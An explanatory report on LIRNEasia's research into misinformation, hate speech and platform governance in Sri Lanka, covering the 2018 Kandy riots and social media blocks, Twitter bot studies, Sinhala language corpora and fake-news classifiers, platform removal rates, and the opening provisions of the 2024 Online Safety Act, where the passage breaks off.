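# LIRNEasia's research on misinformation, hate speech and platform governance in Sri Lanka

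## The 2018 anti-Muslim violence and the social media blocks

LIRNEasia is a think tank in Colombo, Sri Lanka, that works on telecommunications and digital policy across Asia and the Pacific. It surveys users, analyses large datasets and presents the results to governments and regulators to try to influence their decisions. Its funders have included Canada's International Development Research Centre, the British and Swedish government aid agencies and the Ford Foundation.

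LIRNEasia began studying false and hateful content in 2018, after mobs from Sri Lanka's Sinhalese majority attacked Muslims in the central district of Kandy and the government blocked Facebook nationwide for eight days. Its *Misinformation and Language Resources* describes how the work has since expanded to include machine learning models, interviews with fact-checkers, a national survey and experiments with training. Rohan Samarajiva, a former director general of telecommunications in Sri Lanka, is LIRNEasia's founding chair, and Helani Galpaya is its chief executive. Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, a data researcher, did much of the early work on Facebook and the Sinhala language. Isuru Samaratunga, Shenali Bamaramannage and Sachini Ranasinghe presented the later studies of users.

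About three-quarters of Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, who speak Sinhala and are mostly Buddhist. Tamils, the largest minority, speak Tamil and are mostly Hindu. Muslims make up roughly a tenth of the population and are considered a separate community, though most also speak Tamil. The state fought Tamil separatists in a long civil war that ended in 2009 and killed an estimated 100,000 people, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *Mapping Digital Pathways to Peace*. After the war, Buddhist nationalist groups increasingly targeted Muslims.

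LIRNEasia uses "information disorder" as an umbrella term for four kinds of content. Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, as when someone forwards a false warning to relatives. Disinformation is false information that people knowingly share to cause harm. Malinformation is true, often private information, such as a stranger's home address, that people share to cause harm. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group and need not contain a factual claim. In its 2025 results, LIRNEasia often uses "misinformation" for all four. A rumour can change category as it spreads, because the person who invents it knows it is false but those who pass it on usually do not.

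### Digana and Kandy, March 2018

The violence followed a road rage incident in which several Muslim men beat a Sinhalese truck driver, who later died in hospital. In *We Had To Stop Facebook*, published the month after the riots, BuzzFeed News reported that nothing indicated they had attacked him for his ethnicity. Anti-Muslim campaigners nevertheless used his death to call for revenge. One of them, Amith Weerasinghe, had more than 150,000 followers on Facebook. On 5 March he filmed himself in Digana, a small town in the Kandy district, complaining that Muslims had taken over the town and urging local Sinhalese to wake up.

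Residents reported that a mob of at least 200 people set fire to a mosque and the homes of at least 15 Muslims, according to Global Voices' *Netizen Report Sri Lanka blocks social media amid sectarian violence* (2018). The attacks spread to other towns. Death counts differ. Aneez and Sirilal's *Sri Lanka lifts ban on Facebook imposed after spasm of communal violence* (2018) reported at least two deaths, while Newsweek Pakistan's *Colombo failed to stem spread of disinformation despite a social media ban* reported three, along with several hundred burned homes and shops. The government declared a state of emergency, the first since 2011, and police arrested almost 300 people, according to Freedom House's *Sri Lanka*.

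Some posts openly incited violence. Jeevanee Kariyawasam, a lawyer and politician, collected screenshots of posts that called for killing Muslims like dogs and gave detailed instructions for making petrol bombs. Other posts spread rumours. A government spokesman told The New York Times that people were reporting attacks that had never happened, and that readers concluded they were under attack and had to respond (Bateyko, 2018, *Week in Review*).

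Much of the material was harder to classify. A few weeks earlier, in the eastern town of Ampara, a rumour that a Muslim restaurant was putting sterilisation pills in Sinhalese customers' food had set off attacks that wounded at least five people. No such pill exists. In February a Facebook video showed a woman cutting open a bra to reveal blobs of gel in the padding. The video did not name or accuse anyone, so it probably broke none of Facebook's rules, but viewers who knew the older rumour that Muslim shops sold sterilising underwear understood it at once. BuzzFeed News reported that users shared it more than 17,000 times.

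### The block and the case for it

On 7 March the Ministry of Defence ordered a nationwide social media block, and the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission passed the order on to telecom operators. They had to refuse connections to named services but leave the rest of the internet running. Operators cut off Facebook and Instagram entirely, while WhatsApp and Viber could still carry text but no images, audio or video (Gunawardene, 2018, *Debating Social Media Block in Sri Lanka*). The regulator also told operators to slow mobile internet in Kandy. It had set the block at three days, but the government extended it to eight without telling the public.

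The government had a serious argument for the blocks. Rumours were spreading during a riot, and the only body able to remove them was a foreign company that responded slowly, if at all. Harin Fernando, the telecommunications minister, said that Facebook would take three or four months to respond to a complaint. The Centre for Policy Alternatives, a Colombo think tank often critical of the state, had a similar experience. It had sent Facebook a list of 20 hate groups nearly four years earlier, and 16 of them were still there at the end of March 2018. Officials and activists told BuzzFeed News that Facebook had two moderators who could read Sinhala.

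Sri Lanka had no legal authority over Facebook, but it did regulate the telecom companies, and its minister could prohibit whole categories of messages in an emergency, so blocking was the option available to it. Fernando also thought a block would get Facebook's attention. Sri Lanka had only about six million Facebook users, too few to matter commercially, but he expected the company to worry about other countries copying the ban.

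He was right on this last point. Facebook officials flew in from the company's regional office in India for a two-hour meeting at the presidential offices and promised to remove hate speech in local languages faster, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. The government lifted the block within hours. Local groups repeatedly told Article One, a consultancy that later assessed Facebook's human rights record, that the company had been largely unresponsive until the shutdown, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Assessing the human rights impact of the Facebook platform in Sri Lanka*.

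LIRNEasia opposed the block but conceded that it "brought Facebook to the table". Fernando said that Facebook had agreed to deal directly with two government contact points that would flag hate speech. Activists whom Facebook had briefed said it had not agreed to remove anything its own rules did not already cover. LIRNEasia's *Bird By Bird* (2020) describes much of the talk as polite catchphrases that produced no results. The same post calls the block collective punishment, and points out that since 2007 the government had been able to arrest people who incite racial violence but had not done so.

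The block succeeded in getting Facebook to come to Colombo. But the government publicly justified it as a way to stop violence from spreading, and that claim needs different evidence.

### What Wijeratne measured

Wijeratne's analysis, *Sri Lanka's March 2018 Social Media Block, analyzed with data*, came out shortly after the ban and examined the posting times of about 60,000 Facebook posts. If the block had kept people off Facebook, the number of new posts should have collapsed on 7 March and recovered after 15 March.

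Activity during the block was roughly what it had been in January and February, before the riots. Wijeratne compared the block's usefulness to that of "a one-legged man in an ass-kicking contest". A year later he told Snip, in *In the aftermath of Easter Sunday’s attacks, researchers criticize Sri Lanka’s block*, that activity had fallen, but only to its level before the violence.

If Facebook activity fell back to normal, it had been above normal when the riots began, and a defender of the block could argue that it reduced a dangerous surge. The surge might also have faded by itself as the news grew old. Posting times cannot separate these two explanations, but they do show that the government did not switch Facebook off.

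People used virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the block. A VPN sends a user's traffic through another server, usually abroad, so the local operator sees only a connection to that server and can't identify the Facebook traffic to block it. Google searches for "VPN" jumped in Sri Lanka that week. Extremists, journalists and government officials all kept posting. LIRNEasia's summary of the 60,000-post analysis says the block may have put these users' security at risk. Whoever runs a VPN can see which sites its customers visit, and people installing one in a hurry during a riot are unlikely to check who runs it.

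LIRNEasia did not explain in its summary how Wijeratne chose the posts he analysed. A sample drawn from busy public pages would understate the block's effect on ordinary users, who have less reason to use a VPN. The analysis also covers only Facebook, while many of the rumours spread through private WhatsApp groups. Most importantly, Wijeratne counted posts rather than attacks. The riots died down during the block, but the state of emergency and hundreds of arrests came in the same days, so the block's effect on the violence cannot be separated from theirs.

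There is little evidence on violence itself, and it has to come from other sources. The New Statesman (2019) cites a study of India which found that internet shutdowns can be followed by more violent protest, because people who would have organised peaceful demonstrations lose the means to do so. This explanation fits political protest better than mob attacks on neighbours' shops.

### Twitter, during the block and after

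The government did not block Twitter, which became the main public source of news about the violence during the week of the block. False reports appeared there too. One tweet of 7 March suggested that a gang of Muslim men was waiting on the street to attack Sinhalese. No journalist, police officer or witness confirmed it, and the account had posted from Frankfurt.

This comes from Hattotuwa, Wijeratne and Serrato (2018), in *Weaponising 280 characters*, a study for the Centre for Policy Alternatives. Its main subject is something odder. From late March, Sri Lankan Twitter users began to gain 20 to 40 new followers a day that had no biography and no tweets. The researchers asked users to hand over their lists of blocked accounts. Groundviews, a citizen journalism site, and 17 others did so, which produced 40,239 blocks and, once duplicates were out, 5,235 separate accounts. They then counted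 an account as a bot, meaning one that software runs, if it met all of these conditions:

- Twitter had not verified it.
- Its biography was empty.
- It had posted fewer than five tweets in its lifetime.

That left 4,603 accounts, most of them created in 2015 and only 105 in 2018. Because the bots wrote nothing, the researchers studied the people the bots followed. They traced 2,229 of these people and collected the latest tweets of 2,165, for a total of 214,013 tweets. The "200,000 tweets" in the study's subtitle were therefore written by real diplomats, cricketers, politicians and journalists, not by bots. The people followed tended to share a lot of web links, but Hattotuwa and colleagues found no political pattern in whom the bots had chosen to follow.

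The researchers suspected that someone was building a stock of accounts to sell or to use in a future election, which they described as strategic investment. The data are weak evidence for this. The block lists came from a handful of prominent users, out of perhaps 80,000 to 90,000 Sri Lankans on Twitter, and the three rules would also catch real people who opened accounts and never used them. The study does not support the idea that bots drove the Kandy riots, because the wave arrived after the riots were over. Most of those who spread the rumours in March seem to have been real people.

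### Samarajiva's argument from distrust

Samarajiva (2018) drew on research in Myanmar to explain why people believe such rumours. His opinion article, *Banning Social Media Won't Stop Hate Speech*, appeared in The New York Times on 15 March, the day the block ended. LIRNEasia had been studying mobile phone and internet use in Myanmar while anti-Muslim violence was rising there. People usually first saw a false story in what he calls an "affinity circle", a Facebook or WhatsApp group of friends or relatives, so it came from someone they trusted. Most people belong to several such circles, so a recipient would pass the story on to another group, whose members also trusted the sender.

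On this account, the platform makes stories spread quickly, but people believe them because of their relationships with other people. Samarajiva cited a study in which Sinan Aral of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined about 126,000 chains of sharing on Twitter. False stories spread faster and further than true ones, and people contributed more to this difference than bots did.

Samarajiva's central claim was that raising a mob requires mutual distrust and fear, but not access to social media. Anti-minority speech had been part of Sri Lankan politics for decades before Facebook, with Tamils as its main target. Only about 30% of the country was online in 2018, and television and radio dominated the media. In his view, the rioters could just as well have organised by telephone or by talking to neighbours. He saw the block as a "digital curfew", an extension of the colonial practice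 of keeping people off the streets so that crowds cannot form. He thought that imposing it once the mobs were already active was "mere political theater", and that it also silenced people who were trying to calm things down.

A supporter of blocking could accept nearly all of this. If distrust is the standing condition and rumours trigger the violence, slowing rumours for a week might save lives even though the distrust remains. Samarajiva has to reply that the rumours get through anyway, and for that he relies on findings like Wijeratne's. His remark about telephones and fences is a conjecture, and it fits poorly with the fact that Weerasinghe's video reached thousands of people. His stronger point is that the government had months, if not years, to confront the hate groups, but acted when the shops were already burning.

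He wanted the platforms to find hate speech themselves instead of waiting for complaints, media companies of every kind to take responsibility for what they carried, and ordinary people to call out falsehoods.

### The users who approved

LIRNEasia ran the Asian part of AfterAccess, a series of surveys on phone and internet use in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Between December 2018 and January 2019, its interviewers surveyed 2,017 households and individuals in Sri Lanka, in 100 local administrative divisions across all nine provinces. The sample was designed to represent the population aged 15 to 65, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

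Among social media users, 58% thought it right for the government to block social media or the internet during national unrest. Only 26% disagreed, and 16% gave no opinion. Ada Derana's *Social media users say ‘OK’ to blocking during times of unrest* (2019) carries the results in full:

| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social media users | Remembered the March 2018 block | 90% |
| Those who remembered it | It had no impact on their use | 64% |
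| Those who remembered it | It affected them | 33% |
| Those unaffected | Did not rely on social media to keep in touch | 50% |
| Those unaffected | Used a VPN | 22% |

Of those affected by the block, 59% mentioned losing access to content and 33% losing contact with relatives. Only 5% reported harm to a business.

Galpaya called the findings surprising and said that LIRNEasia did not seek to justify blocks with them. She took the VPN figure as a sign that bans do little against hate speech, since people find other ways to talk and rumours probably just move offline. The findings only partly support this view. The VPN users made up 22% of the unaffected, or about 14% of everyone who remembered the block, while a much larger group noticed no difference because they did not depend on social media. An article on the website techyes, citing The New York Times, reports one official's estimate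 that nearly three million people used VPNs during the block, which would be about half of the country's Facebook users. This is hard to reconcile with the survey figure, although some of the people affected by the block may also have used VPNs.

The survey and Wijeratne's analysis may not agree. He found that posting stayed at normal levels during the block, while a third of the users who remembered it said it had affected them. These findings can both be true if the heaviest posters were the quickest to install a VPN and the people who stopped using social media had mostly read posts rather than written them.

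The 58% figure measures opinion on whether blocking is right, not whether it works. People may approve of a measure more readily when it has caused them little trouble. The figure's margin of error is wider than 3.3 points because only some respondents used social media, but the 32-point lead would remain clear even with a considerably wider margin. The published results give no breakdown by community, so they don't show whether Muslims in Kandy, whom the government said it was protecting, viewed the block differently.

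The finding was also awkward for LIRNEasia because its experts had called the block ineffective and wrong, while most of the users they were defending supported the block. LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess findings from Sri Lanka released in Colombo today (Event Report)* (2019) records that Galpaya gave the results to the minister for digital infrastructure on 22 May 2019. The government had just blocked social media three more times.

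### The blocks of 2019 and 2022

On Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019, suicide bombers attacked churches and luxury hotels, killing more than 250 people. The government blocked Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, WhatsApp and other services the same day, saying that false news reports were spreading. This time the block had supporters abroad. The New York Times column *Sri Lanka Shut Down Social Media. My First Thought Was ‘Good.’* welcomed it because it could save lives and because the companies seemed unable to control their platforms.

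Wijeratne told Snip that he had still seen rumours on Facebook and WhatsApp while both were officially unavailable, including hoax warnings of another attack, stories about poisoned drinking water and a claim that police would arrest anyone using a VPN. He argued that an effective block would require something like China's national firewall, at a cost of millions of dollars. On 13 May, amid new anti-Muslim riots, the government imposed its third block within a month and added Twitter, as NetBlocks' *Sri Lanka blocks social media for third time in one month* (2019) documents. The AfterAccess interviews had ended before the bombings, so the 58% figure cannot reflect the shock they caused.

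The government blocked social media again in April 2022, this time in response to protests. Sri Lanka had run out of foreign currency, and crowds were demanding that President Gotabaya Rajapaksa resign. The Ministry of Defence again gave the order through the regulator, according to the Internet Society's *Sri Lanka*, and the blocked services now included Twitter, TikTok and Telegram. The stated aim was to keep people calm. International Media Support's *OccupyGalleFace Sri Lanka’s digital generation defies information clampdown* reports that operators complied but showed customers notices saying the government had ordered the block.

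The 2022 social media block lasted about 16 hours and appears to have been the last nationwide one. Madory, an analyst at the network monitoring company Kentik, saw traffic from Facebook to Sri Lanka drop away for 15 hours while traffic from other sources surged, which he attributed to VPNs and alternative services. A tracking firm estimated that demand for VPNs rose by 17,000% in a day, according to The Star's *VPN use spikes in Sri Lanka after social media ban* (2022). Namal Rajapaksa, the president's nephew and the state minister for digital technology, was using a VPN himself and posted that VPNs made such bans "completely useless", The Morning reported.

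Samarajiva wrote in 2018 that blanket bans set a bad precedent for free expression, and the 2022 case bears out his worry. The government first used the power against messages that endangered a minority, then in 2022 used it against people protesting about the government. In LIRNEasia's *The Control of Hate Speech on Social Media* (2021), Wijeratne proposed leaving the platforms running, detecting the hate speech on them and limiting it by law. He acknowledged that this would be technically harder than a block.

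## Automated moderation in Sinhala and Tamil

Facebook officials who came to Colombo during the 2018 block promised to remove hate speech in local languages faster. At Facebook's scale, people alone cannot handle content moderation, which means deciding whether to remove, label or demote what users post. Sri Lanka had 4.4 million daily Facebook users in 2018, according to Article One's human rights assessment. By September of that year, 57 moderators covered the country, or about one for every 77,000 daily users.

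Wijeratne accepted that any answer to hate speech must include automation, remarking that Facebook would otherwise have to hire half of its users to review what the other half wrote. He wanted people and software to work together, as in advanced chess, where a human and a computer play as a team. Software would handle the routine majority of posts, and people would judge the unusual ones. Software can also check a post as soon as it goes up, which matters during a riot, and it reduces moderators' exposure to work that has caused post-traumatic stress disorder.

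### What Facebook did after the riots

For its assessment, Article One interviewed 29 organisations in 2018 and observed focus groups that Facebook ran with 150 of its users. Sissons and Warofka noted in *An Update on Facebook's Human Rights Work in Asia* (2020) that Facebook paid for the assessment but Article One kept editorial control. Article One concluded that Facebook had responded slowly, and that its staff's limited knowledge of local languages and culture may have contributed to harm offline. Most of the civil society groups it interviewed said they had tried to alert Facebook to misuse of the platform, some as early as 2009.

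Facebook released a summary of the findings in May 2020 and apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted", as the South China Morning Post's *Facebook apologises for ‘misuse of platform’* reported. In IHRB's *Making Facebook’s New Human Rights Policy Real*, a researcher who had written about the platform's role in Sri Lankan unrest since 2013 criticised the company for not saying whether it had done enough to stop the incitement.

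In its *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020), a reply to Article One, Facebook conceded that it had lacked significant staff or technology specific to Sri Lanka when the riots began. By the end of 2018 it had hired "dozens more" moderators who spoke Sinhala and Tamil, and had started running software that looked for hate speech in Sinhala without waiting for users to report it. It also reported round-the-clock moderation in both languages. The reply doesn't give figures for how much hate speech the software caught or missed, and it mentions no equivalent software for Tamil.

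In April 2018 the Centre for Policy Alternatives reported in its *Open letter to Facebook* (2018) that posts promoting the harassment of women also kept appearing in Tamil, although Facebook should have found it easier to moderate a language so widely used in India. The Centre also objected that nobody outside the company knew who was reviewing Sinhala posts. Article One later recommended that Facebook publish the number of its moderators by language. In its reply, Facebook listed several steps towards transparency, but publishing these numbers was not among them.

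Some of Facebook's changes didn't require software to read any language. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, stopped users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, and later cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times. Facebook credited the second limit with reducing the spread of such messages by 70%. Facebook also demoted posts that users reshared frequently. These measures slow true warnings along with false ones, but they work as well in Sinhala as in English.

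### Why the software struggled

LIRNEasia wanted to know why so much Sinhala hate speech was still on Facebook if its AI was as good as the company claimed. Part of the answer is how text classifiers work. People first label many posts as hateful or harmless. The software then finds which words and phrases tend to go with each label, and uses those patterns to sort new posts. If the labellers disagree about what hate speech is, the patterns will be unreliable.

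Annotators often disagree about what counts as hate speech. LIRNEasia described hate speech as varying with place, time, the groups involved and the political context. Researchers use several definitions even in English, and any dataset reflects its annotators' definition. Posts that only hint at an accusation, like the 2018 bra video, are especially hard to label.

The targets of hate speech also change with the news. UN Sri Lanka's *Harmful Speech in Sri Lanka* (2024), a regular bulletin, recorded an eightfold rise in hate speech against ethnic and religious minorities after the presidential election of September 2024, including abuse of minority communities for how they had voted. A few months later UN Sri Lanka recorded calls to exclude Rohingya refugees who had just landed in the country. Training a classifier on rumours about sterilisation pills would have done little to help it detect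 either kind of speech.

The second problem was that Sinhala is what computational linguists call a resource-poor language, with little of the text data and few of the software tools that automated processing needs. In English, a beginner can download a large body of text and pick out its main topics by following a tutorial. Wijeratne estimated that in hundreds of other languages the same tasks ranged from taking a year or two of funded research to being impossible. Progress in English doesn't automatically carry over to other languages, because they differ in grammar and in how they form words. When researchers ran topic-finding software on the same European Parliament proceedings in 11 languages, they got different results for each.

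The little Sinhala text the tools had been trained on also differed from the Sinhala people post online. Sinhala has a formal variety, used on Wikipedia, and a colloquial one, used in speech and posts. Online, people also mix in English words or type Sinhala in English letters. Models from Facebook's research lab appeared to have been trained mainly on Wikipedia, and when Wijeratne's team tried them on colloquial posts, one classified mixed Sinhala as Punjabi. Wijeratne and de Silva (2020) also report, in *Sinhala Language Corpora and Stopwords from a Decade of Sri Lankan Facebook*, that the software labelled a Sinhala political slogan in English letters as a mixture of English and Indonesian.

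Such a mistake would matter if a platform chose a hate speech filter based on the language it detected in a post. The mislabelled post would go to a Punjabi filter, which would not work on it. However, Wijeratne had tested tools that Facebook released to the public. The software Facebook used for moderation may have been better or worse, and outsiders could not check.

### The Facebook corpora

LIRNEasia decided to build some of the missing resources itself, including a corpus, which is a large body of text that researchers collect for analysis or for training software. Facebook had a lot of everyday Sinhala, so LIRNEasia applied at the end of 2018 to use CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for following posts on public pages. It got access about a year later.

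Wijeratne and de Silva downloaded 1.82 million posts that Sri Lankan pages had published between January 2010 and early February 2020. The larger corpus contains the posts with usable text, about 1.5 million from 533 pages. It mixes Sinhala, Tamil and English and has 29.5 million words, or 28.8 million without web addresses. The smaller corpus contains only Sinhala and has 5,402,760 words from 420 pages. The paper's abstract and LIRNEasia's announcement both misprint the word count as "5,402,76". LIRNEasia released both corpora for anyone to use.

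Wijeratne and de Silva also produced a list of Sinhala stopwords, which are words such as "the" and "from" that are so common that analysts usually delete them before processing a text. They chose the words by frequency alone, and because the pages posted so much about politics, the list includes "president", "minister" and "Rajapaksa", the surname of two presidents. An analyst who deleted these words before searching for political rumours could no longer tell whom many of the rumours were about.

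The corpora also capture less everyday speech than LIRNEasia had hoped to study. They contain posts from the pages of politicians, celebrities, sports channels and media companies, but not ordinary users' own posts. Radio and news stations contributed the most. Latin letters appeared in 27% of the Sinhala posts, some of them from web addresses, and the researchers stripped these letters out to make the smaller corpus. This removed much of the mixed language that Facebook's tools had handled poorly, though the larger corpus retains it. Neither corpus is labelled for hate speech, so neither can train a hate speech classifier by itself. LIRNEasia described them as a foundation for others to build on.

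### How much data a classifier needs

LIRNEasia then turned from hate speech to false news. In *Artificial Intelligence for Factchecking*, Wijeratne and Attanayake (2021) argued for using AI to assist fact-checkers, and LIRNEasia (2022) published a white paper on using AI to classify misinformation. A fact-checking organisation that wants such a tool needs to know how many examples to label and how much computing to pay for.

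Wijeratne (2021), in *How Much Bullshit Do We Need?*, tested the effect of training data size on four English datasets, the largest containing 500,000 news articles. He trained five common algorithms on each dataset, then repeatedly halved the training data and retrained them until only a few hundred documents remained. He did three runs at each size, for a total of 435 models.

On the largest dataset, some algorithms passed 90% accuracy with only 781 training examples, but gaining one more percentage point at the top end took about 200,000 additional labelled articles. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes, were usually the most accurate. But with 400,000 articles they took nearly 12 hours to train, while XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, took two and a half minutes and was almost as accurate. Wijeratne recommended XGBoost as the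 default.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks. In at least one dataset, the false articles came from websites that a detection tool had flagged as unreliable, and the real ones came from elsewhere. A classifier could do well by recognising the writing style of certain websites. A fourth dataset contained short political statements that fact-checkers had rated individually on a six-step scale. Published deep learning systems had scored only about 0.22 out of 1 on it, and Wijeratne's simpler models beat that score. Six labels are harder to get right than two, but the gap between these results and the 90% figure also suggests that judging a single claim is much harder than recognising a type of publisher.

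None of these models could check facts. They used counts of individual words, ignoring word order, and Wijeratne had removed all numbers from the text beforehand, so they could not have distinguished a true report of 2 deaths from an otherwise identical false report of 200.

### True, false or uncertain

Three days after that paper, LIRNEasia published a Sinhala dataset to try the same methods on. For *A Corpus and Machine Learning Models for Fake News Classification in Sinhala*, Jayawickrama, Ranasinghe and colleagues collected articles, mostly from late 2020, from 27 Sinhala news websites and drew a random sample of 3,000. Three annotators divided the articles among themselves and checked each one against sources on a ranked list supplied by Watchdog, a Sri Lankan fact-checking group that Wijeratne had co-founded. They generally needed two sources from the top rank or three from the second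 to call an article credible or false. A Watchdog fact-checker then reviewed random samples to keep errors below about 5%.

The sample contained only 27 articles that the annotators could show to be false, so the researchers added 576 items from fact-checkers. The full dataset has 3,576 documents:

| Label | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | Everything checked out | 1,003 |
| Partial | The main point was true but a minor fact was false | 118 |
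| False | The main point was false | 568 |
| Uncertain | The sources could not settle it | 1,887 |

They trained the five algorithms on equal numbers of documents from each class, leaving out the partial ones. The F1 scores below combine two measures, how often a label is right when the model applies it and what share of the documents deserving that label the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Class | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Random forests | XGBoost | Support vector machines |
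|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible or false | Credible | 0.792 | 0.822 | 0.841 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| | False | 0.631 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.817 |
| Credible or uncertain | Credible | 0.598 | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.843 |
| | Uncertain | 0.764 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| All three | Credible | 0.521 | 0.705 | 0.725 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| | False | 0.162 | 0.798 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.808 |
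| | Uncertain | 0.550 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.808 | 0.817 |

In the first test, every algorithm did worse on false documents than on credible ones. With three classes, Naive Bayes, the simplest method, identified almost no false documents, while the other four algorithms did worst on credible ones.

The scores for false documents are probably too high. Of the 568 false documents, 541 came from fact-checkers, while every credible one came from a news website. The researchers copied only the rumours, not the fact-checkers' explanations, but a rumour still reads differently from a news article, so the models may have learned to tell these two kinds of text apart.

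The rarity of false articles is a further obstacle. A classifier that correctly labelled 82% of both true and false articles would catch about 22 of the 27 known false ones in the original 3,000. If all the others were true, it would also wrongly flag about 535 of them. A fact-checker would have to read about 24 true articles for each false one, and a platform that automatically removed flagged articles would mostly remove true ones.

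Jayawickrama and colleagues proposed sorting credible articles from uncertain ones instead. Sri Lanka has few news outlets, and many have political ties, so there are often too few reliable sources to settle whether a story is true. Fact-checkers spend their time investigating these stories, and a tool that picks them out could save them work. This test also avoids the flaw in the first one, because all the credible and uncertain articles came from news websites.

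The proposal suits fact-checkers better than platforms. Under the annotators' rules, a true story that only one newspaper had uncovered would count as uncertain because no other source could confirm it. A platform that removed or demoted uncertain articles would punish original reporting, including reporting on the government.

### What has changed since

The 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Today's large language models take word order and context into account, which the five algorithms could not do, and have learned from far more text. Sri Lankan fact-checkers have also begun to use AI. In November 2023 LIRNEasia was testing Dissect, an AI-assisted fact-checking web tool built under Watchdog that works with Sinhala websites (*Introducing Dissect*, 2023).

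Platforms may still moderate Sinhala and Tamil poorly even with better models. In *Platform accountability and elections*, Samaraweera (2026) still described the platforms' enforcement systems as struggling with local politics and languages. LIRNEasia held a public panel in Colombo in November 2026 on how developers could make large language models support local languages, which suggests it did not consider the problem solved.

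Access to data got worse when Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. LIRNEasia had used the tool to build the corpora. According to LIRNEasia's *fact checkers Archives*, Sri Lankan fact-checkers and journalists interviewed for a 2022 study had named it among their everyday tools. The UN's monitors in Sri Lanka have said that CrowdTangle's closure made Facebook harder to monitor.

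In January 2025 Meta announced major changes to its moderation policy. UN Sri Lanka warned that weaker protections for women, sexual minorities and immigrants might lead to less removal of content attacking them, but said the effect in Sri Lanka was unclear. Platforms removed a smaller share of the content that monitors reported in January and February. TikTok had removed none of the 84 videos reported in February by the time the UN published its figures. Meta's announcement cannot fully explain the decline, because TikTok and YouTube do not belong to Meta and removal rates on all three platforms had already fallen in December.

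The rates have moved up and down since then. The UN's bulletins for April, May, June and July 2025 give the share of reported items that each platform removed, with the number of reports in brackets:

| Month | Facebook | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 31% (185) | 49% (69) | 0% (29) |
| May | 33% (297) | 23% (105) | 16% (80) |
| June | 62% (130) | 69% (118) | 9% (45) |
| July | 37% (181) | 60% (119) | 14% (37) |

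These figures measure how platforms responded to content that human monitors had already found and reported, not how well software detects hate speech. Facebook decided that 55% of the items reported in July did not break its rules, so most of what it left up reflects a disagreement about what should be removed. The UN counts disinformation and harassment as harmful speech along with hate speech, and a platform's rules may be narrower. YouTube's problem was partly delay, since it took more than a week to respond to two-thirds of July's reports.

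TikTok reports much better figures. It removed 1.44 million videos in Sri Lanka in the second quarter of 2025 and found 99% of them before anyone complained, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q2 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The 99% is a share of the videos TikTok removed, so it leaves out violating videos that TikTok missed. The total covers every kind of rule violation and isn't broken down by language.

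Automated tools accounted for 77% of TikTok's removals in Sri Lanka and 86% worldwide. Of the videos it removed, TikTok took down 79% within 24 hours in Sri Lanka and 94% worldwide. Weaker software for Sinhala and Tamil could explain both gaps, but so could a different mix of violations.

LIRNEasia's 2020 diagnosis therefore still holds in part. The abuse after the 2024 election shows that hate speech keeps changing, as the diagnosis described. Its complaint about missing language tools is somewhat out of date, partly because of LIRNEasia's own work. Outsiders still can't tell how accurate the platforms' software is in Sinhala or Tamil, and they have had less data to assess it with since CrowdTangle closed.

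In July 2020 LIRNEasia estimated that a robust understanding of the language of Sinhala hate speech was "probably five years" away. On 3 July 2025 it brought together experts on disinformation from South Asia and Africa for a panel on using AI against the information disorder. According to LIRNEasia's *AI and Misinformation Archives*, the panel's question was whether AI could help solve the problems it creates, especially during elections.

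## Regulating platforms and online speech by law

Sri Lanka already had a law against inciting communal hatred when the 2018 riots began. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty that Sri Lanka ratified in 1980, requires states to ban the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The ICCPR Act of 2007 put that ban into domestic law. LIRNEasia complained that the authorities then failed to use it against the people who stirred up violence.

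When the authorities did use the ICCPR Act, they sometimes picked the wrong targets. In *Better Moderation of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Jayasinha and de Mel (2021), of the Colombo think tank Verité Research, cite the arrest of the writer Shakthika Sathkumara under the Act as an example of governments using hate speech laws to silence dissent. Verité also did the research for Democracy Reporting International's *Regulating Social Media in Sri Lanka* (2020), which concluded that existing laws already covered online hate speech and disinformation. The danger, according to the report, was selective enforcement, with police ignoring blatant violations while pursuing speech outside the laws' reasonable scope.

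A new offence would do little about that, because the same police would enforce it. But the older laws left a gap. They punished speakers, usually after a post had spread, and as of 2021 no Sri Lankan law directly required platforms to remove anything.

In the policy brief *The Control of Hate Speech on Social Media*, which drew on discussions with Facebook, Wijeratne proposed detecting hate speech and limiting it by law instead of blocking platforms. He also proposed a role for governments in curbing its spread, which LIRNEasia presented as a lesson for countries across the global south. The proposal depends on software that struggled with Sinhala, and on a government that would define hate speech narrowly and apply the definition to its own supporters. The way the ICCPR Act has been used gives little reason to expect the government to do this.

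### How the Online Safety Act works

The *Online Safety Act, No. 9 of 2024*, which Parliament eventually passed, is mostly about false statements. It provides for a five-member Online Safety Commission. The President nominates the members, and the Constitutional Council, which vets senior state appointments, approves or rejects them.

The Commission can investigate with help from the police, tell people to stop communicating a "prohibited statement", and tell internet providers or platforms to block or remove it. It can require them to give anyone harmed by a statement a chance to reply. It can also issue codes of practice, register social media sites and run a website that corrects false claims.

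Prohibited statements are, in essence, those that commit one of the Act's offences. The main ones carry these maximum penalties, and a court can impose prison, a fine or both:

| Section | Offence | Prison | Fine (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Threatening national security, public health or public order, or promoting ill-will between classes of people, by a false statement | 5 years | 500,000 |
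| 14 | Provoking a riot by a false statement, if the riot happens | 5 years | 500,000 |
| 16 | Deliberately outraging religious feelings by a false statement | 3 years | 300,000 |
| 17 | Online cheating | 7 years | 700,000 |
| 19 | Inciting mutiny or offences against the state by a false statement | 7 years | 700,000 |
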